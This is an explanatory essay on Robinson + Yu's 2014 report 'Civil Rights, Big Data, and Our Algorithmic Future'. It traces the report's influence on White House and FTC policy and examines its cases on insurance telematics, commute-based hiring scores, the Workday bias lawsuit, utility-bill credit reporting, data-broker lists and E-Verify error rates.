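# Robinson + Yu's 2014 report "Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future"

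## How the report came about and what policymakers did with it

Robinson + Yu's *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future*, published on 12 September 2014, is a 34-page collection of short case studies about the data and computer systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job, a cheap insurance rate or a visit from the police. Robinson + Yu was a consultancy of technologists who worked with civil rights groups. Two of its principals, David Robinson and Harlan Yu, wrote the report with their colleague Aaron Rieke, and the Ford Foundation funded it.

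Wade Henderson, president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American rights organisations, wrote the foreword. It begins with Ferguson, Missouri, where a white police officer had shot dead Michael Brown, an unarmed black teenager, five weeks earlier. Henderson asks how differently the investigations might have gone if the officer had worn a camera. Henderson argues that this could be called a big data issue or a criminal justice issue, because the two labels now cover many of the same questions.

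The next four chapters each present three cases. The chapter on financial inclusion covers insurance priced from personal data, lists of struggling households that data brokers sell to marketers, and credit scores based partly on utility bills. The chapter on jobs covers E-Verify (the government database that employers use to check whether new hires may work in the United States), hiring software that marks applicants down for a long commute, and online ads that hint at an arrest record when someone searches for a name common among black Americans. The chapter on criminal justice covers Chicago's computer-generated list of people likely to be involved in violence, police secrecy about surveillance equipment, and body-worn cameras. The last chapter covers phone-record surveillance in drug cases, officials who misuse government databases, and the census.

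The report gives its recommendations within the individual cases rather than in a list at the end. One is that credit-data companies should let outsiders reproduce their studies. Another is that private firms that analyse data for a city should meet the standards of openness that bind the city itself. Not all twelve cases are warnings, as the report includes body cameras and the census mainly as sources of data that could help people. Body cameras also make no decisions about anyone, so "algorithmic" only loosely describes a fair part of the contents. All the cases involve records about people and the question of who gains or loses when an institution acts on them.

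### Four terms

Robinson + Yu do not define "big data". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, later used the term in *Big Data* (2016) for several things happening at once: companies collect data about consumers almost everywhere, storage has become very cheap, and new tools draw connections and make predictions from the data. At an FTC workshop in 2014, Gene Gsell of the software company SAS defined it more modestly as more data than your organisation can handle.

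Disparate impact, a term from discrimination law, occurs when a company's policy looks neutral but falls much harder on a legally protected group. A lender who refuses single people because they are single commits disparate treatment instead, even if single people are statistically less likely to repay. A company can defend a policy that has a disparate impact by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, but the defence fails if a less harmful method would reasonably meet the same need. The exact test varies by statute.

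A proxy is a permitted piece of data, such as an address, that partly reveals a trait such as race. Redlining is the practice of refusing loans or services to whole neighbourhoods, historically those of racial minorities. The two are linked when a lender deletes race from a scoring model but keeps the postcode. Because American neighbourhoods are often segregated, the postcode may restore much of the deleted information. The lender may not know this is happening because, as the FTC observed, analysts may lack the information to tell whether their results have such an effect.

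### The White House review and the Principles

The report belongs to a debate that began with public anger over the National Security Agency's mass collection of data about Americans. In response, President Obama announced a 90-day study of big data more generally in a speech on 17 January 2014, according to Government Technology's *7 Things to Know About the White House Big Data Report*. John Podesta, the president's counselor, led the study, which was meant to find out whether existing privacy laws and policies were adequate. Civil rights were not an obvious part of that brief.

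Fourteen organisations set out to make them one. On 27 February, "with the clock ticking" on the 90 days, as the Leadership Conference's *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014) put it, they issued a one-page statement, the *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*. It makes five demands:

- Stop high-tech profiling. Tools that can assemble a detailed picture of any person or group need clear limits and robust audits.
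- Ensure fairness in automated decisions. The test for computerised decisions about employment, health, education and lending should be their effect on real people, if necessary with independent review.
- Preserve constitutional principles. Police need search warrants and independent oversight, and government databases must not undermine privacy or freedom of association.
- Enhance individual control of personal information. People should have a meaningful say in what companies gather and share about them, and government should not get non-public information without judicial process.
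- Protect people from inaccurate data. Anyone affected by an important decision should be able to see the data behind it and correct mistakes.

The signatories were the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Asian Americans Advancing Justice — AAJC, the Center for Media Justice, ColorOfChange, Common Cause, Free Press, the Leadership Conference, the NAACP, the National Council of La Raza, the National Hispanic Media Coalition, the National Urban League, the NOW Foundation, the New America Foundation's Open Technology Institute, and Public Knowledge. Robinson + Yu advised the coalition on technical matters but did not sign. The coalition said national civil rights organisations had never before spoken publicly about privacy and big data.

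The most substantial argument is in the demand about automated decisions, where the signatories say that systems "blind to the preexisting disparities" between communities can easily make those disparities worse. This applies the logic of disparate impact to software: a program can discriminate even if it doesn't use race as an input.

Podesta's team took at least some notice of civil rights concerns. In *White House says big data could be used to discriminate against Americans*, an Associated Press story of 26 April, Sullivan (2014) reported that "an unexpected concern emerged" while officials met business leaders and privacy advocates, namely that companies could use big data in ways that led to discrimination. Civil rights leaders had told the White House about employers who map where applicants live and rate them on it. But Sullivan wrote that the advocates "could not offer specific examples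 of such injustices" and instead described how someone could misuse the data.

How damaging the lack of examples was depends on what counts as one. The Wall Street Journal had already named a firm in 2012 that scored job applicants on their commutes, but the advocates presumably could not point to a person who had lost a job because of such a score. Robinson + Yu's September 2014 report partly fills this gap by naming companies and government programmes and giving error rates, though its hiring case does not include a rejected applicant either. Robinson + Yu say they wrote the report because the Principles had brought an "outpouring of interest" and people wanted the concrete cases behind them. They do not present it as a reply to the Associated Press. They ask, "How and where, exactly, does big data become a civil rights issue?" and promise only to begin an answer.

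The White House (2014) published its findings on 1 May as *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values*. Citing the Principles in a footnote, Podesta and the other officials wrote that secret consumer scores had led the civil rights community to fear that neutral-looking algorithms would hide a new form of "redlining" in the digital economy. The officials also wanted federal civil rights and consumer agencies to develop the technical skill to detect discriminatory effects and to plan for investigating them. The Leadership Conference singled out this passage for approval in *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Privacy*.

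The footnote is modest evidence of influence, but together with Sullivan's account of the meetings, it supports the view that advocates helped put discrimination on the agenda of a review that had not set out to study it. In *Where the White House "Big Data" Report Falls Short* (McKenzie, 2014), Chris Calabrese of the ACLU called the mere acknowledgement huge but said that "eventually, reports are not going to be enough." Seeta Peña Gangadharan of the Open Technology Institute wanted to know what it would take for government to carry out a real disparate impact analysis rather than suggest one.

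Robinson + Yu's report appeared more than four months after the White House review ended, so it could not have shaped the review. Its examples do not help to trace influence either, because several were already in circulation. Podesta's team had discussed E-Verify, described Chicago's list of roughly 400 people, and quoted data brokers' category names, such as "Ethnic Second-City Strugglers" and "Rural and Barely Making It", from the same Senate inquiry that Robinson + Yu would cite. The published documents don't show whether the coalition and its technical adviser had suggested some of these examples to the White House or everyone was reading the same newspapers and Senate reports.

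### Three days later, at the FTC

Robinson + Yu timed the report's release for an FTC workshop on big data and the poor. On Friday, 12 September, the Leadership Conference's *New Report Highlights Where Big Data and Civil Rights Intersect* (2014) announced that the firm would present its findings there the following Monday. Robinson sat on the opening panel, and the FTC's transcript, *Big Data* (2014), gives the argument at more length than the report does.

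Robinson first discussed errors in data. A company may collect data to decide who gets a leaflet in the post, and it matters little if much of that data is wrong. Another company may then use the same data to decide that certain people are probably fraudsters and refuse to deal with them. Robinson was confident that businesses would make their systems as accurate as profit required. But wrongly excluding the occasional minority customer is, at some level, "a cost of doing business", and a business may accept more of these errors than is acceptable as a civil rights matter.

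Suppose a shop's fraud filter turns away one honest customer in a hundred. The shop loses about one per cent of its honest trade, and if a better filter costs more than that, it will rationally stop improving the one it has. Now suppose the honest customers turned away come mostly from one group, and every other shop in town buys the same filter. Some people can then hardly shop at all, even though each shop's decision still makes financial sense.

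Mallory Duncan of the National Retail Federation objected to extending the argument from credit to commerce in general. Duncan said that access to credit is essentially a fundamental right in the United States, unlike access to a high-end men's fashion catalogue. If 95 per cent of a dealer's best prospects for a $200,000 sports car are men, Duncan argued, making the dealer write to more women wastes money and helps nobody. Kristin Amerling, an investigator for the Senate Commerce Committee, replied that the lists on sale went well beyond cars and catalogues to people with diabetes, Alzheimer's disease or depression. Duncan's distinction seems sound, but it does not address Robinson's example, in which a business uses data collected for marketing to decide whether to deal with someone at all.

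Gsell objected that more data often gives people opportunities they would otherwise miss. Schools in North Carolina had relied on teachers to recommend pupils for eighth-grade algebra. An analysis of earlier test scores found 20 per cent more pupils who could take the class, and 97 per cent of them got through it. Robinson also saw benefits in more data, and had argued on the same panel that utility payments could reveal creditworthy people whom ordinary scores miss, but he saw a legal problem. Under US credit rules, a lender may use a factor that correlates with race only if the factor predicts repayment and has an understandable relationship to it. Big data is attractive because it turns up relationships nobody would have guessed, but those are the hardest to explain to a regulator or to the person refused credit.

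Towards the end, Robinson predicted that better practices would emerge over the next five or ten years, probably through collaboration between companies and advocates and "probably outside of the legislative process". Robinson doubted that the credit-reporting model, which includes a duty to tell people why they were turned down, could be extended to marketing without constitutional problems. Robinson also thought that many companies wanted to behave well but had no benchmark for judging whether they did. This approach is noticeably softer than the Principles, which call for disclosure and a right of correction without saying that companies may provide them voluntarily.

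The workshop's moderator, Katherine Armstrong of the FTC, also repeated one of the report's figures without its qualifications. Robinson + Yu had written, citing a credit-industry association, that as many as 70 million Americans either have no credit score or have a lower one than their full financial history would justify. By Monday morning, Armstrong was telling the room that according to "David's paper" 70 million consumers do not have credit scores.

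### Who cited it

The clearest trace of the report in later policy is in the FTC's January 2016 report. Six of its footnotes cite a comment that Robinson filed for the firm on 31 October 2014, one of 65 the agency received. Four of them give page numbers: 8–9 on the targeting of vulnerable consumers, 10–11 on utility bills, 15 on commuting and hiring, and 16–17 on the arrest-record ads. "Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future" discusses the same subjects on the same pages, so the comment was almost certainly that report, resubmitted.

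Most of these citations are supporting ones. On utility bills, the FTC lists Robinson + Yu beside the National Consumer Law Center and others who had made similar points, and on the ads, it mainly cites Latanya Sweeney's original research. If the report changed anything in the FTC's document, it was probably the hiring example. The FTC describes one company that found that employees who live nearby stay longer, and another that left distance out of its scoring for fear of racial discrimination. Robinson + Yu had brought the two cases together from separate magazine and newspaper stories, and the FTC cites them first for the example. The FTC also used both cases in its executive summary to illustrate its advice that companies should weigh predictive value against fairness.

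The FTC cites Robinson's spoken remarks in at least five more footnotes, but not in the passage closest to the argument about acceptable error. There the agency reasons that if only 30 per cent of nappy buyers want an advertisement for baby formula, the rest can throw it away with little harm, whereas similar inaccuracy in decisions about credit or housing could do substantial harm. The footnote credits several other writers on data and privacy. Robinson had made a similar argument, but so had others, so the resemblance does not show that he influenced the FTC.

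The same caution applies to the White House's two sequels to its own review. The February 2015 sequel dealt with differential pricing, which means charging different customers different prices, and one of its arguments was at odds with the report's concerns. The FTC quotes White House economists as arguing that if disadvantaged groups are more sensitive to price than other people, competitive markets should give them lower prices, though the economists conceded that such groups may face less competition. The May 2016 sequel, on algorithmic systems and civil rights, covered credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice. Three of those subjects overlap with Robinson + Yu's chapters, but they also overlap with the Principles and the original review, so the choice of subjects does not show where the White House got them.

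The FTC responded cautiously. The commissioners explained how existing credit, discrimination and consumer laws apply to big data, offered companies a set of questions to consider, and said they were not trying to identify gaps in the law. They also included the views of critics who thought the concerns were overstated because any statistical analysis can produce a disparate impact and good data can expose bias in human decisions. One commissioner, Maureen Ohlhausen, added a separate statement urging that any assessment of harm from inaccurate data consider competition. For the time being, federal consumer policy stayed close to what Robinson had predicted, with guidance and companies' own sense of responsibility supplementing the old statutes.

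The warmest early praise came from people connected to the report. On the day of release, the Leadership Conference circulated praise for "this incredible report" from Malkia Cyril, director of the Center for Media Justice. Cyril's centre had signed the Principles, and the report thanks Cyril for commenting on a draft. It also thanks Calabrese and Gangadharan, and a member of the Leadership Conference's staff helped to run the publicity. The praise is therefore better evidence of what the coalition wanted to say in 2014 than of how the argument struck outsiders. These connections don't weaken the report's cases, which depend on their sources.

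Robinson + Yu later took the name Upturn and kept working on the same subjects. Upturn's web page for Rieke, Robinson and Yu's *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future* lists calls for Facebook to protect its users from discrimination in housing, credit and jobs; an argument in The Atlantic that online advertising makes civil rights laws harder to enforce; and a MacArthur Foundation project on the risk scores that courts use before trial. It also lists a letter to Axon's ethics board about the danger of adding real-time face recognition to body-worn cameras, which Axon makes and Henderson's foreword had recommended.

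## Accurate predictions that can still be unfair

The first case in Robinson + Yu's report is harder than Robinson's example of the fraud filter, which concerned mistakes that a business has little reason to fix. Here the business may have made no statistical mistake. An insurer finds that people who share some trait, such as driving late at night, cost it more on average, and charges all of them more. The average is correct, but many people in the group are no riskier than anyone else, because the trait only stands in for whatever causes the accidents. Some of them cannot change the trait, so the higher price can't prompt them to drive better and is "simply an added cost".

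This argument concerns civil rights only if the people stuck with the trait are disproportionately poor or from racial minorities. Each case needs its own evidence of this, and the report provides much more for some cases than for others.

### Car insurance and the night shift

In 2011 the American car insurer Progressive began offering Snapshot, a device that records how and when a customer drives. Customers had to install it to get the company's best rates, and they earned discounts by braking smoothly, driving little and avoiding late-night trips. Robinson + Yu, citing research from the Urban Institute, point out that people on low incomes, many of them people of colour, are more likely to work night shifts and to live far from their jobs. The device records the time of a trip but not the reason for it, so the insurer puts a nurse driving home from work in the same group as someone driving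 home drunk from a party.

In an invented example, an insurer covers 980 sober drivers, who each cost it $500 a year, and 20 drunk drivers, who each cost it $2,000. The total is $530,000, so a single price for all 1,000 drivers would be $530. Now suppose the 20 drunk drivers drive at night, as do 80 sober shift workers, and the insurer prices night drivers separately. Those 100 drivers cost $80,000 in total, so each would pay $800.

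| Drivers | Number | Cost of each | Common price | Separate prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, daytime | 900 | $500 | $530 | $500 |
| Sober, night shift | 80 | $500 | $530 | $800 |
| Drunk, night | 20 | $2,000 | $530 | $800 |

The $800 price matches the group's average cost, but not the cost of any driver in it. Under the common price, each sober driver pays $30 towards the cost of the drunk drivers. This is risk pooling, which Robinson + Yu call a fundamental purpose of insurance. Under separate prices, the day drivers stop contributing, so the subsidy comes from 80 shift workers instead of all 980 sober drivers. Each shift worker contributes $300, and each drunk driver still pays $1,200 less than they cost.

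Robinson + Yu acknowledge that the sober shift worker does cost somewhat more to insure, because a drunk driver is more likely to hit someone who is out at night. They object mainly to the rest of the surcharge, which the worker pays because the insurer can't tell whether he or she drives drunk.

Insurers can reply that 900 people out of 1,000 now pay less, and that the old price made them subsidise drunk drivers. They can also argue that if a rival offers day drivers a price of $510, all 900 may leave, and an insurer that kept the common price will be left with customers who pay $530 and cost $800. No single company can preserve the pool for long, even if it wants to protect shift workers. A rule that binds every insurer could preserve it. Lawmakers have banned useful predictors before. Boucher and Pigeon (2024), in *Balancing Risk Assessment and Social Fairness*, note that Montana barred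 insurers from pricing by sex in 1985 and that the European Union did the same for car insurance in 2012.

A different defence is that tracking makes people drive more safely. Ben-Shahar (2023), a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that these programmes produce "robust gains" in safety and that resistance to such technology does devastating harm to society. Night-shift workers would also benefit, since they use the same roads. Robinson + Yu accept this defence for harsh braking, which a driver can change, but not for night work, which a driver mostly can't. That seems right, and it suggests that insurers could keep the devices but base prices on braking rather than time of day. Even then, testers at Consumer Reports warned that customers might keep going when they should stop, to avoid a penalty for braking hard.

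The report neglects what is probably the industry's best argument, that tracking can make prices fairer than they were before. Consumer Reports found in an investigation of the tracking programmes that insurers had already added credit scores, education and job titles to their formulas. Henry Kowal of the driving-data company Arity argues in Insurance Business' *Can telematics drive fairness in auto insurance by reducing bias?* that records of actual driving can correct the biases in such factors. The same article cites a ProPublica investigation in Illinois, where insurers often charged drivers in minority neighbourhoods up to 30 per cent more.

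Accident risk does not fully explain gaps of this kind. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017) compares insurers' quotes with the minority share of each postcode's population, after adjusting for the risk there. A link remained for some insurers. The link for one of them, Auto Owners in Illinois, was so strong that chance alone would produce it less than once in a thousand times. A careful shift worker in a minority neighbourhood may therefore already be overpaying because of their address, and a tracking device could lower their bill even while it penalises them for the hours they drive.

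Whether it does so depends on how much of the old formula the new data can replace. Boucher and Pigeon tested this on 100,000 artificial policies modelled on the records of a large Canadian insurer, then checked the results against the real records. Data on mileage, hard braking, hard acceleration and days of the week driven greatly reduced the need to price by age, sex and marital status. The same data seemed to reduce the need for credit scores and territory, two of the factors critics most often describe as proxies for race and income, but that effect shrank considerably with the real records. Boucher and Pigeon had no data on race. Their variables also cover rush-hour driving but not late-night driving, so the study cannot show how a programme like Snapshot affects people who work night shifts.

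There is little direct evidence on that point. Consumer Reports found that the programmes may penalise people who drive to or from a late shift, a group in which Black, Latino and low-income workers are over-represented. Michael DeLong of the Consumer Federation of America makes the same complaint in PropertyCasualty360's *Trouble with telematics* (2024). *Nightly Automobile Claims Prediction from Telematics-Derived Features* (2022) instead lists expected savings for most drivers, "especially drivers in the lower income category", among the advantages of usage-based pricing, but it takes this claim from earlier work and does not test it. Both claims could be true, since many poor people drive very little. None of these sources compares night-shift workers' premiums before and after tracking. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) asked states to make insurers test their programmes for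 disparate impact by race, which would help to settle the question. In August 2026 the federation was still involved in disputes over the rules, opposing a California bill on insurance based on driving data.

Consent has also become less clear since 2014. A Snapshot customer at least had to plug in the device. PropertyCasualty360 describes a 65-year-old who considered himself a safe driver but whose premium rose 21 per cent because of a report compiled from data his Chevrolet had collected.

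Robinson + Yu's second insurance example concerns the health of an applicant's neighbours rather than a driver's hours. At an actuaries' conference in 2010, consultants from Deloitte described a model that used thousands of outside data sources, including what people buy, to predict the health of life-insurance applicants. They said its accuracy was close to that of a medical exam and that it could predict whether someone had any of 17 diseases. Its inputs included the health of people living nearby, in areas as small as two city blocks. If an insurer set prices with it, a healthy person in a poor neighbourhood would pay more than an equally healthy person in a richer one. Robinson + Yu do not name an insurer that had done this, and the harm would be smaller if a healthy applicant could still ask for a medical exam.

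The sober shift worker is overcharged because the pricing is not specific enough, although Robinson + Yu blame both harms on its new "level of specificity". That worker would pay $530 if the insurer had no data on hours, $800 if it had that data but could not detect drunk driving, and $500 if a device could detect drunk driving. More data would also help the healthy person with unhealthy neighbours, but not a person who really is ill, who loses the protection of the pool because the prediction is correct. Better models can fix misclassification, but addressing the loss of pooling requires deciding who ought to pay.

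### Hiring by commute

In hiring, a bad prediction denies someone the chance of a job. Robinson + Yu quote a 2012 Wall Street Journal story about Kenexa, a hiring-analytics firm that IBM later owned. Kenexa asked applicants for call-centre and fast-food jobs to choose their commute time from a list that ran from under 10 minutes to over 45, and gave longer commutes lower scores. Evolv, a competitor, never scored distance, because neighbourhoods differ in their racial make-up and the practice might break equal-employment rules. But Evolv did report the distance to some clients, and nothing in the quoted passage suggests that those clients had to ignore it.

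Employers have a sensible reason to care how far applicants live from work. People who live nearby tend to stay longer, and replacing staff is expensive. But somebody who has kept a job an hour away for ten years gets the same low mark as somebody who will quit in a month, and it isn't realistic to move house to improve a score for a fast-food job. Robinson + Yu add that the people who live far from the jobs are often in poor areas and disproportionately people of colour. Evolv's choice to leave distance out of its hiring scores matters legally as well as morally, because an employer can't defend a harmful method as a business need if a less harmful one would do. Evolv evidently thought it could sell scores without distance, but Robinson + Yu don't say how much accuracy it gave up, so the example only suggests that the less harmful method would be good enough.

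The lack of an injured applicant is a gap in this case, but it may result from the practice itself, since rejected applicants rarely see their scores.

### Workday and the federal retreat

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race. They also argue that Workday trains its software on employers' existing workforces, so it may reproduce old biases.

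Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claim proceed. Her June 2026 ruling went further, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let a claim proceed that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. The reasoning is close to that in Robinson + Yu's commute case, with an employment gap in place of a long commute. Workday replies that its tools look only at job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

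More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the wider class action that the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments:

- For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, Workday says, there is no evidence that its AI scored them at all.
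- Each customer decides whether to switch the disputed features on and how to configure them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case does not record it.
- Applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not.

The last comparison is weaker than it sounds because people join such a suit after employers reject or ignore them, so their stories will look alike whether or not the software affected their applications. The plaintiffs also have a difficulty, since a string of rejections does not by itself show discrimination. Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications in 2024, and its customers made about 27 million offers, roughly one for every thirteen applications. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Twelve years after Robinson + Yu's report,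 it is still hard to show that a particular score kept a particular person from getting a job.

Claims Journal notes that there have been few other suits, perhaps because applicants often don't know that an employer used such software. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

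Federal policy has moved the other way. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued a legal opinion against the doctrine. O'Neil (2026), in *Trump Admin Strikes Against DEI on 'Disparate Impact'*, welcomed the opinion as setting the law straight.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, has been withdrawing its data collection and guidance piece by piece. In July 2026 it voted to scrap the EEO-1, the form on which larger employers count their staff by race and sex. Morrissette (2026) urged readers to oppose this in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*. In October the EEOC announced a vote to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, which set out good practice for screening applicants with a criminal history (Colvin,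 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The agency has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Littler (2026), an employment law firm, counted about 97 substantive EEOC lawsuits in fiscal 2026 and saw a general trend towards fewer.

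None of this repeals the 1991 statute in which Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law, so private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still rely on it. But they will have to pay for the statistics themselves and will have less public data to draw on.

### Utility bills as credit history

Robinson + Yu treat credit as the case where more data might do the most good. Lenders cannot score people who have never had a loan or a credit card, though many of them pay their electricity and phone bills every month. The Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC), an industry-funded research group, claims "overwhelming and incontrovertible" evidence that adding these payments to credit files would help people on low incomes. It says this is true whether the benefit is measured by changes in scores or by how many applicants a lender could accept at a given default rate.

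The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, reached the opposite conclusion. It argued that full reporting would record every short delay and add new negative marks to many poor households' credit reports. It also suspected that the industry wanted utility bills at the top of the "payment pile". Some states protect poor households from disconnection, and families sensibly use that protection to delay a bill when money is short.

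At the FTC workshop, Robinson explained how state heating assistance could conflict with lenders' use of utility payment records. Several New England states help people keep the heat on in winter, but a household qualifies only by showing that it has fallen behind on its bill. If lenders also see the missed payments, the household has to damage its credit to get that help. Robinson thought states could redesign the programmes to avoid this.

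PERC and the Law Center could both be right about the facts. Average scores may rise because most people pay on time, while households that fall behind each winter get lower scores. Robinson + Yu saw "some strong evidence" that the data could help marginalised groups, but would not take the industry's word for it, since much of PERC's underlying data was proprietary and outsiders could not reproduce the studies. They also wanted a wider debate, because employers and landlords use credit reports too, and nobody had tested those uses as thoroughly as lending. Their verdict is sensible. Even a published average would not settle the dispute, because outside researchers would need to see the results for households that pay late.

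Gene Gsell of SAS told the workshop about a large car company that had used more data to approve people with poor conventional scores. He said those borrowers defaulted less often than the company's borrowers as a whole. If so, the company had been turning away good customers by relying on the old scores. But Gsell's firm sells such analysis, and when the moderator asked how the scoring worked, he said, "I can't tell you what the algorithm does." Since 2019 the credit bureau Experian has let consumers add on-time utility and phone payments to their own files. This avoids the Law Center's main objection, because paying a winter bill late doesn't count against them, but it gives lenders less information than the full reporting PERC wanted.

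Gsell's answer would conflict with Robinson's two-part test for credit factors, which requires an understandable link with repayment as well as a statistical one. Joseph Turow of the University of Pennsylvania had given the panel an imaginary case in which a shop finds that city customers who buy vegetable seeds become less profitable. The shop may never learn that some of them have lost their jobs and started growing food for their grandchildren. Robinson said that a lender might have to leave seed purchases out of a credit model even if they predicted default better than ordinary financial facts. Utility bill payments should pass the test, since it is easy to see why a person who pays one bill might pay another.

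The test has a limit that Robinson did not mention. Night driving and long commutes are also understandable predictors. A similar rule for insurance or hiring would exclude predictors like vegetable seeds but do little to protect night-shift workers or applicants who live far from the job.

### Lists of people short of money

Data brokers are companies that collect and sell information about people, usually without dealing with them directly. They guess that someone is married from the title "Mrs." or wealthy from their neighbourhood, and they sell marketers lists of people, priced per thousand names. Robinson + Yu quote list titles from a Senate inquiry, among them "Retiring on Empty: Singles" and "Credit Crunched: City Families". Brokers also sold "Assimilation Codes", which showed how familiar a person was with English. The Senate investigators warned that such products would probably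 appeal to sellers of high-cost loans.

Robinson + Yu grant that targeted marketing can connect poor people, or people who speak other languages, with products they want. A credit union with a cheap loan and a payday lender might buy the same list. But they worry that precise lists make vulnerable people easy to find, given the long history of predatory lending. A more accurate list makes the harm worse, because more of a predatory lender's mailings reach people desperate enough to accept.

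The report objects that people can correct their credit histories but have no similar right over a broker's profile. Kristin Amerling told the FTC workshop that Senate investigators had found brokers' contracts that forbade customers to reveal where the data came from, and that several large brokers refused to name their sources or customers even to the committee. A few brokers did let people see and correct their records, but this helped little when most people had never heard of the company. Correction also doesn't help a family accurately listed as short of money, which would benefit more from a right to get off the list.

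How existing law applies depends largely on what the buyer does with the data. The FTC explained in 2016 that a broker who sells profiles for decisions about credit, jobs, insurance or housing may count as a credit-reporting company, with duties to keep the data accurate and let people see and correct it. The agency had already reached settlements with brokers that advertised profiles for screening employees and tenants. These duties mostly don't apply to marketing lists. Advertising a loan to one community is unlikely to break the credit discrimination law by itself if anyone may apply, though the Justice Department has sometimes used a lender's advertising choices as evidence of discrimination. The FTC also warned companies not to sell data to customers they know, or have reason to know, will use it to defraud or discriminate.

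In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to bring many more brokers under the credit-reporting rules, but withdrew the plan in May 2025. California went further with its 2023 Delete Act, which lets residents use a single request to ask every registered broker to erase their data, and required brokers to start acting on those requests in August 2026.

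## Errors and learned patterns that fall unequally

More accurate records would help a worker whom a government computer fails to recognise, but not a family correctly listed as short of money. In Robinson + Yu's E-Verify case, such mistakes happen to some groups far more often than to others. Their cases on search advertising and predictive policing concern systems that learn from records of clicks or arrests. If those records already reflect unequal treatment, a system can pass the inequality on even when it reproduces their patterns perfectly.

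### Wrong notices from E-Verify

An employer who uses E-Verify enters a new worker's name, date of birth, Social Security number, and citizenship or immigration status. The program checks the name, birth date, and number against the Social Security Administration's records. A match is usually enough to clear a citizen at once. A noncitizen must also match the Department of Homeland Security's records, so an error in either set of records can cause a mismatch.

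Westat's *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* (2012), which the department commissioned, gives the fullest account of what goes wrong. Social Security's database kept up to 21 characters of a surname, a permanent resident's card up to 30, and the arrival record that many temporary residents use only 19. A 25-letter surname therefore fit on the card but lost four letters in Social Security's database and six in the arrival record. Clerks may also swap the given name and surname of someone from a country where the surname comes first, or drop half of a double Spanish surname. People change their names when they marry, divorce or naturalise, and a database keeps the old name until somebody updates it.

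A matching program can allow for some of these differences by accepting names in either order or ignoring a hyphen. Each allowance makes it easier for an unauthorised worker to pass. Robinson + Yu reasonably object that the government keeps the exact rules secret, but Westat's figures suggest that out-of-date records did more damage than strict matching. In 94 per cent of the name mismatches that workers cleared up with Social Security, the agency apparently changed its own record. Reversed names and punctuation accounted for about 1 per cent each. Robinson + Yu attribute the whole 94 per cent to legal name changes, but Westat's category also includes mistakes in the original record. A permanent resident who took a spouse's name had to pay $450 for Homeland Security to update the record and issue new papers.

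If a noncitizen's details don't match, Homeland Security staff first search more databases by hand. If that fails, E-Verify sends the employer a "tentative nonconfirmation", and the employer must tell the worker in writing. At the time of Westat's study, a worker contesting a Social Security mismatch had eight federal working days to contact the agency and had to visit an office with proof such as a marriage certificate. A worker contesting a Homeland Security mismatch started with a phone call. If the worker did nothing, a final notice followed on the tenth working day, and the government expected the employer to dismiss the worker promptly. Employers may not punish workers for a tentative notice, but Robinson + Yu cite reports that some cut pay, delayed training or restricted work.

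Robinson + Yu take their error rates from Westat. The table adds Westat's figures for all of fiscal 2009 and converts the quarterly rates into numbers of people.

| Authorised workers | Wrong notices, April–June 2010 | Per 100,000 workers | Wrong notices, fiscal 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 0.2% | 200 | 0.2% |
| Permanent residents | 0.9% | 900 | 0.7% |
| Other noncitizens | 5.4% | 5,400 | 4.2% |

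The report gives the rates correctly but doesn't mention that they cover a single quarter. On those figures, noncitizens without permanent residence were 27 times as likely as citizens to get a wrong notice, compared with 21 times over fiscal 2009. Between spring 2005 and spring 2010, their rate of wrong notices ranged from 3.0 to 7.1 per cent, partly because the group was relatively small, so Westat preferred to combine all noncitizens. The combined rate for the 2010 quarter was 2.0 per cent, ten times the citizens' rate.

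Wade Henderson's foreword says that workers born abroad faced an error rate 20 times that of American-born workers. His figure counts naturalised citizens as foreign-born, while the table counts them as citizens. Errors were especially common for them because Social Security often didn't know they had become citizens. The White House review used an evaluation from 2009, which put the rates at 0.3 per cent for citizens and 2.1 per cent for noncitizens, a ratio of seven. The gap runs in the same direction in every version, but its size depends heavily on the period and on who is in each group.

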